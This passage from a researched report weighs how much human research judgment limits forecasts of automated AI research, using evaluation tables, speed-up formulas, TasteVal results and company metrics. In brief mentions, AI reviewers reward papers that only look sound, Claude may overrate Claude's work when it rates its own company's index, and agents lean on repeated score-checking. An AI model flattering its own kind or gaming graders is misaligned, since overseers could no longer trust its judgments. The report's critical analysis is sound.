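| Rubric with an AI judge (*Into the Unknown*) | Question and success conditions fixed, method mostly open | Under half an hour per paper, plus scientists' time to set the criteria | 135 papers | High with the same judge | No credit for good work that the rubric didn't anticipate |
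| AI reviewer, paper only (Zhang and colleagues) | Agent picks the question within a field | Very low | 117 papers | High with the same reviewer | Rewards papers that only look sound |
| Inspection of the files (Zhang and colleagues) | Same | Low for AI reviewers, higher for people | 117 papers | Fairly high for mismatches, lower for rigor | Says little about whether the research matters |
| Blind peer review (AI Scientist-v2) | Agent can choose almost everything | Several reviewers' time per paper | 3 papers | Low | Luck, and rejections that developers don't report |
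| Shadow evaluation (Kirgis and colleagues) | Question fixed, answer open | Days of work by rare experts | 2 papers and one rerun | Needs new unpublished papers each time | Graders' biases and the tiny sample |

Combining the methods would make better use of experts' time. An AI judge with access to the files could screen out untrustworthy papers, and experts could read the rest. In *Into the Unknown*, this would have left experts 21 papers to read instead of 135, though someone would need to read a sample of the discarded ones to check whether the judge was too strict. Each remaining paper would need more than one reader, because the researchers who rated proposals for TASTE agreed barely more often than chance before they discussed them, and METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

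## Does the missing work matter for forecasts of automated AI research?

Forecasters could ignore judgment-heavy work if it took researchers an hour a week, but if it took half their time, AI systems would still be far from doing the whole job even with a perfect score on every gradable task. Researchers have described how they spend their time, but nobody has measured how much of it goes to judgment-heavy work.

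### How much of the job is judgment-heavy?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from interviews in 2024, before AI agents wrote most of the code at leading companies. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers and engineers what their work consisted of and which parts AI might take over. Six of them stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are extremely important. One explained that a project on an unimportant topic will probably produce an unimportant result. But planning and forming hypotheses seemed to take little dedicated time, far less than writing code and debugging.

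All eight researchers expected AI to take over mainly implementation in the next five years, not forming hypotheses or analyzing results. The two most optimistic predicted agents that would write and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, and Owen inferred from their accounts that this could automate half or more of their work. At the other extreme, one researcher considered a productivity gain of 20% to 50% a very optimistic upper limit. The optimists look more accurate on coding. By mid-2026, Claude was writing about four-fifths of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

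The other half of the work includes judgment, but also reading, talking to colleagues and keeping large clusters of machines running. Judgment is also mixed in with other tasks. A researcher who finds an odd number while debugging, for example, has to decide whether it is a bug or a discovery. Another of Owen's interviewees argued that writing the code yourself helps you understand a new experiment well enough to work out later why it failed. If that is right, automating the coding could make some of the judgment slower.

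A later newsletter post from Epoch AI proposes a more systematic list of what the job contains, modeled on O*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. The first task in the O*NET entry closest to a frontier AI researcher is analyzing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which is so broad that it covers almost everything such a researcher does. The post sorts more than 60 narrower tasks, such as catching problems during a training run, into six categories. It rates each task from 0 to 5 for how much current AI systems automate it. It tries to divide the work more finely where it takes taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people seem to disagree about how soon AI will be able to do this.

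The authors want the list to keep forecasters from "streetlighting", which means extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure. A forecaster could use it to see which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers. But the ratings are the authors' own opinions, and the post doesn't estimate how much time each task takes. Automating 40 of the 60 tasks could therefore free most of a researcher's week or very little of it. We also don't know how the share of time spent on each task differs between junior and senior staff, or how much faster people make decisions when AI helps them.

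### What a small share can do to the total

Suppose judgment-heavy work takes up a share $h$ of working time and stays at human speed, while AI makes everything else $k$ times faster. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes $h + (1-h)/k$, so the overall speed-up is

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + \frac{1-h}{k}}$$

With $h = 0.3$ and $k = 10$, the speed-up is 1/(0.3 + 0.07), or 2.7. Even if everything else took no time, it could not exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3.

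| Share of time that stays at human speed | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reports a clear example, in which Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint.

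Once AI has made the gradable work much faster, speeding it up further adds little to the overall speed-up. With $h = 0.3$, making the gradable work 100 times faster instead of 10 raises the overall speed-up only from 2.7 to 3.3. Helping people make their decisions in half the time would raise it from 2.7 to 4.5. A forecaster who can't tell whether $h$ is 5% or 30% doesn't know whether the ceiling on the overall speed-up is 20 or 3.3, and can't find out from benchmarks of gradable work.

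The formula treats $h$ as fixed, although faster experiments may produce more results for people to interpret. It also assumes that the company doesn't hire more people to make the decisions, and it ignores the time that experiments take to run. If a training run takes a week, an agent that writes the code in a minute still has to wait a week for the result.

The assumption most open to dispute is that extra experiments can't replace judgment. Suppose one project in three succeeds when people make the decisions. With $h = 0.3$ and $k = 10$, the team finishes 2.7 times as many projects as before, so it has 2.7 times as many successes. If agents make the decisions too, the team finishes ten times as many projects. Even if only one in ten of those succeeds, it has three times as many successes as before. So handing decisions to an agent with much worse judgment can produce successes slightly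 faster than waiting for people.

It also uses much more computing, because each success now takes ten projects' worth of experiments instead of three. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with final training runs taking the rest. A company that already uses most of its computing for experiments could find it hard to triple the number it runs for each success.

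### Is the missing work a bottleneck?

Kirgis and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that the missing work matters, since the agents in their shadow evaluations failed mainly at research decisions, not at engineering. If those results are typical, faster engineering will soon leave human judgment as the main limit on progress. But they acknowledge that they don't know how much of the progress at the frontier depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from tuning and scaling known methods, agents could contribute a great deal even if they still write bad papers.

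Cunningham and colleagues show how such a bottleneck would affect AI progress. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Suppose training involves two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the efficiencies of the two processes, the overall efficiency $A$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

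Now suppose the two processes cost the same and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost from 1 to 0.55, which raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8. No improvement to the second process can raise overall efficiency by more than a factor of 2. This is the speed-up formula with $h = 0.5$, applied to computing costs instead of working time.

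Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other process. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, such as in designing a new model architecture. A forecaster who extrapolated from the middle of a spurt would overestimate later progress.

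### Is hill-climbing enough?

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Automating AI Research* that AI research may not need much of the missing work. He gives a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. He doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but he considers such ideas rare even among people, and gives the transformer (the design behind today's language models) as one example. He says most progress comes from scaling up a system that works, finding out what breaks, fixing it and scaling up again.

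Clark's evidence comes mostly from benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, agents reproduce a paper's results using its code. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, agents train small language models to do better on a set of tests. By April 2026, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, while versions trained by professional researchers scored 51%. Clark considers this a demanding comparison because those researchers worked at leading companies.

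TasteVal gives Clark's argument some support, because its human experts also did well without inventing anything. However, nearly all the tasks Clark lists come with a metric or a correct answer. They are good evidence that agents can do the engineering, but they can't show how heavily progress depends on the rest of the work. Clark says it isn't clear how much of AI research, as opposed to engineering, AI can automate. He also expects AI systems to advance more slowly if they can't generate new insights.

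He finds only weak signs of creativity so far. In one project, mathematicians directed a Gemini model at about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, only one of which they considered interesting. That rate would be poor if someone had to read 700 serious proposals for training runs. It is more tolerable in mathematics, where an expert can usually confirm a proof without waiting for an experiment.

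Hill-climbing could also accelerate progress in some abilities and not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad capabilities, which affect the wider economy but don't feed back into faster AI research. AI systems might therefore become much better at optimizing software, and so improve their own training, without improving as quickly at work that is hard to check.

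A more troubling possibility for forecasts is that AI research itself is divided between work that can be graded automatically and work that requires judgment. Cunningham and colleagues think agents could make real progress on benchmarks while remaining weaker at making major breakthroughs or developing qualities such as "vision" and "taste". They add that narrow progress might still help with other work. For example, an agent trying only to raise its score might discover a way for models to learn from far less data, which would help with almost everything.

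One can therefore agree with Clark that agents will soon improve AI systems without much human help and still doubt that the improvement will continue for long. Two of the coauthors write in a METR research note (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Does judgment improve along with everything else?

If AI systems get better at judgment as they get better at other work, the share $h$ won't stay at human speed, and benchmarks that leave out judgment may still predict roughly when AI judgment will arrive. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, expect something like this. They forecast when AI will become a superhuman coder, able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Their definition doesn't require research taste,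 but they estimate that the first superhuman coder will have at least as much of it as a median researcher at the frontier.

The best evidence for this position again comes from TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted each model's compute multiplier against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general capability. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and has doubled with every 4.6 points since. So the ability to design experiments has kept up as models have improved at other things, and lately it has risen faster.

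Anthropic's comparison of next steps in real research sessions suggests a similar trend. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models released in 2025 did better than the human researcher 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. The percentages themselves are hard to interpret because of how Anthropic chose and judged the cases, but the increase may be more reliable if all the models faced the same test.

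However, both axes in Jaffe and Sherburn's plot come from benchmarks, and TasteVal's tasks give quick feedback on problems someone else chose. A close relationship between two measurable abilities doesn't show that a third, which nobody measures well, will improve with them. Hall and Myers's results in political science suggest that judgment may improve unevenly, with the ability to choose problems improving last.

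These positions are partly compatible. Clark thinks engineering may be enough and also expects models to become more creative if current trends continue. Kirgis and colleagues could be right about today's agents even if that creativity arrives in two years. The dispute is largely about how long human judgment will remain the bottleneck, which is why forecasters have tried to quantify it.

### Months added for missing feedback

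Lifland and Jurkovic made their forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In the "benchmarks and gaps" version, they first estimated when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. They then listed what such a system would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

One gap concerns work without external feedback. To cross it, a system has to complete large software projects without ready-made tests and with only a vague description of what to deliver. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

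| Forecaster | Median size of the feedback gap | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 3 months | 0.5 to 18 months |
| Lifland | 6 months | 0.8 to 45 months |
| FutureSearch | 18.3 months | 1.7 to 58 months |

Lifland started from how much agents gain on RE-Bench by checking their scores and keeping the best of many attempts. He guessed that agents would be set back 1 to 18 months without this advantage. He then multiplied that delay by 2 to 10, because RE-Bench without scores is still easier to evaluate than the hardest real work. Finally, he multiplied by 10% to 50%, because a system that can complete massive coding projects will already have learned to cope with a lot of poor feedback. The geometric means of these ranges multiply to about 4 months, fairly close to the 6 he used. But each range is a guess, and their combined uncertainty is very large.

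Jurkovic's median of 3 months is harder to reconcile with his reasoning. He estimated the whole gap at 12 to 24 months and expected earlier progress to have closed about half of it, which would leave 6 to 12 months. He also found that agents' performance on METR's messier tasks lagged their performance on its tidier ones by about 15 months for short tasks and 7 months for long ones. The median is 3 months because the model takes the geometric mean of the two ends of his interval. He set the lower end at half a month, partly because he thought training on easily graded tasks might transfer well to other tasks. If he had set it at two months, the median would have doubled to 6 months.

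The FutureSearch forecasters thought the gap would take much longer to close. They pointed out that agents on RE-Bench had used the scoring function about 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts used it 3.4 times, and that much of the agents' success came from adjusting settings and checking the result. Without a score, an agent would also have to work out what dozens of colleagues want when their goals are unclear and keep changing. The forecasters' median gaps add up to about 32 months more than Lifland's, and the feedback gap accounts for 12 of those months, more than any other gap. The delay in calendar time would be smaller, because in the model AI speeds up research along the way.

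Lifland had considered the same worry. He wrote that progress on easily evaluated benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him and others, while the effect on real work was smaller than he would have expected. He replied that someone who can finish very long projects has already solved many vague problems within them. That is plausible for software, where a long project involves many decisions that no test covers. In May 2025, he revised his forecast after suggestions from a reader, which moved the median for this model from December 2028 to March 2030. None of the changes he listed altered the feedback gap.

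Even a correct estimate of this gap would cover only part of the missing work. The definition of a superhuman coder includes carrying out experiments but explicitly excludes coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue. A system could therefore cross the gap by turning a vague request into excellent software, yet still be unable to judge which software would be worth building.

### Putting a measurement of taste into the forecasts

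The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues released in December 2025, treats research taste separately from coding. After AI has fully automated coding, the speed of progress in the model depends heavily on how quickly taste improves. Until recently, forecasters had to set that rate by expert judgment. Under Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026, taste doubles with each gain of about 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

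Jaffe and Sherburn replaced this with TasteVal's 4.6 points and ran 10,000 simulations. The median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people, moved from mid-2030 (2030.5) to late 2028 (2028.9). The probability of it arriving before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. In some simulations, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last, which the model's developers call a taste-only singularity. The share of simulations with this outcome rose from 51% to 88%.

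Jaffe and Sherburn call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The extrapolations depend on the assumptions that the fast trend since December 2025 will continue and that it would be the same in frontier development, where experiments are far larger. They also depend on the assumption that the parts of taste TasteVal doesn't measure, such as the ability to pick worthwhile problems, improve as fast as the parts it does. This amounts to assuming that the third position is correct. If that ability improves more slowly, the dates are too early.

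The measurement of 4.6 points suggests earlier dates, but it also doesn't rule out the 8 that Kokotajlo was already using, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8.

Cunningham and colleagues ask a different question: whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any increase in people or computing. By their rough calculation, this requires each extra ECI point to raise research productivity by about 15%. To estimate the actual figure, they started from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from a time when the benefit of AI was uncertain, so the average gain per point is

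$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 0.09$$

or 9%. To reach 15% per point, staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, although they expect the gain per point to be rising. One advantage of this approach is that staff presumably had their whole job in mind, including the parts no benchmark covers. The disadvantage is that people are unreliable judges of their own productivity.

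The calculation doesn't include the possibility that better taste makes experiments more efficient. When Jaffe and Sherburn added this, the result depended on how valuable a more capable AI researcher is compared with more copies of the same one. Cunningham and colleagues represent this with $\gamma$, which they put between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.2, a model that scores one point higher on the ECI is as valuable as having about 22% more copies of the old model. With taste included, progress sustains itself if $\gamma$ is above about 0.21, as it is in most of that range.

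But this result assumes that AI directs every experiment and that the company spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the range for $\gamma$, and it doesn't sustain itself at all once experiments account for more than about 30% of spending. As in the speed-up formula, the conclusion can change if people still do a moderate amount of the work.

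### What the companies measure themselves

Anthropic points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, because that requires evidence from inside the companies. In September 2026, it published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. A few days before the index came out, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set for September.

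Both measures concern real work at the companies, including tasks for which nobody had written a grader. They differ mainly in how much judgment they require. OpenAI's intern does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. A system could meet that definition without being able to choose a problem. Anthropic's index is more relevant to the missing work, because leading research seems to involve more than carrying out instructions. But Claude leads it under human supervision, so people may still make the most important decisions.

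| Measure | What it adds to benchmarks | What it can't show | Who makes the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | How much real research work Claude leads | How much faster research goes as a result | Anthropic's own models |
| OpenAI's research intern | Success on real tasks lasting days | Whether AI can set research priorities | OpenAI |
| Surveys of staff | Effect on the whole job | Whether people's impressions are right | The staff themselves |

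Both companies produced their own headline figures. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models for the ratings, which raises the usual doubts about AI judges, and Claude may also overrate work by Claude. OpenAI's success rates may not account for errors that nobody noticed. Both companies benefit commercially from appearing to be ahead, although a high figure may also lead to regulation.

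Even if the 26% is accurate, a forecaster can't put it directly into the speed-up formula. Treating the remaining 74% as work at human speed would cap the speed-up at 1/0.74, or about 1.35. But Claude also helps with much of the work it doesn't lead, so the true speed-up could be higher. It could be lower if people spend a lot of time supervising the 26%. The index would be more useful alongside figures for how long people spend on each kind of work, which Epoch AI's list of tasks could help a company collect.

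The companies' own expectations vary. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the scenario Anthropic considers most likely is that AI keeps accelerating software engineering but people stay in control of research and development. That sounds more cautious than Clark's 60%, although a company could keep people in charge of research even if its models could do the work without them.

How a company divides its computing may be more revealing than ratings, because giving more to agents leaves less for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently believes these agents are much more valuable than before. But the figure is for coding, where a script can already check much of the work, so it is weak evidence of how much OpenAI trusts its agents to decide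 what to build.
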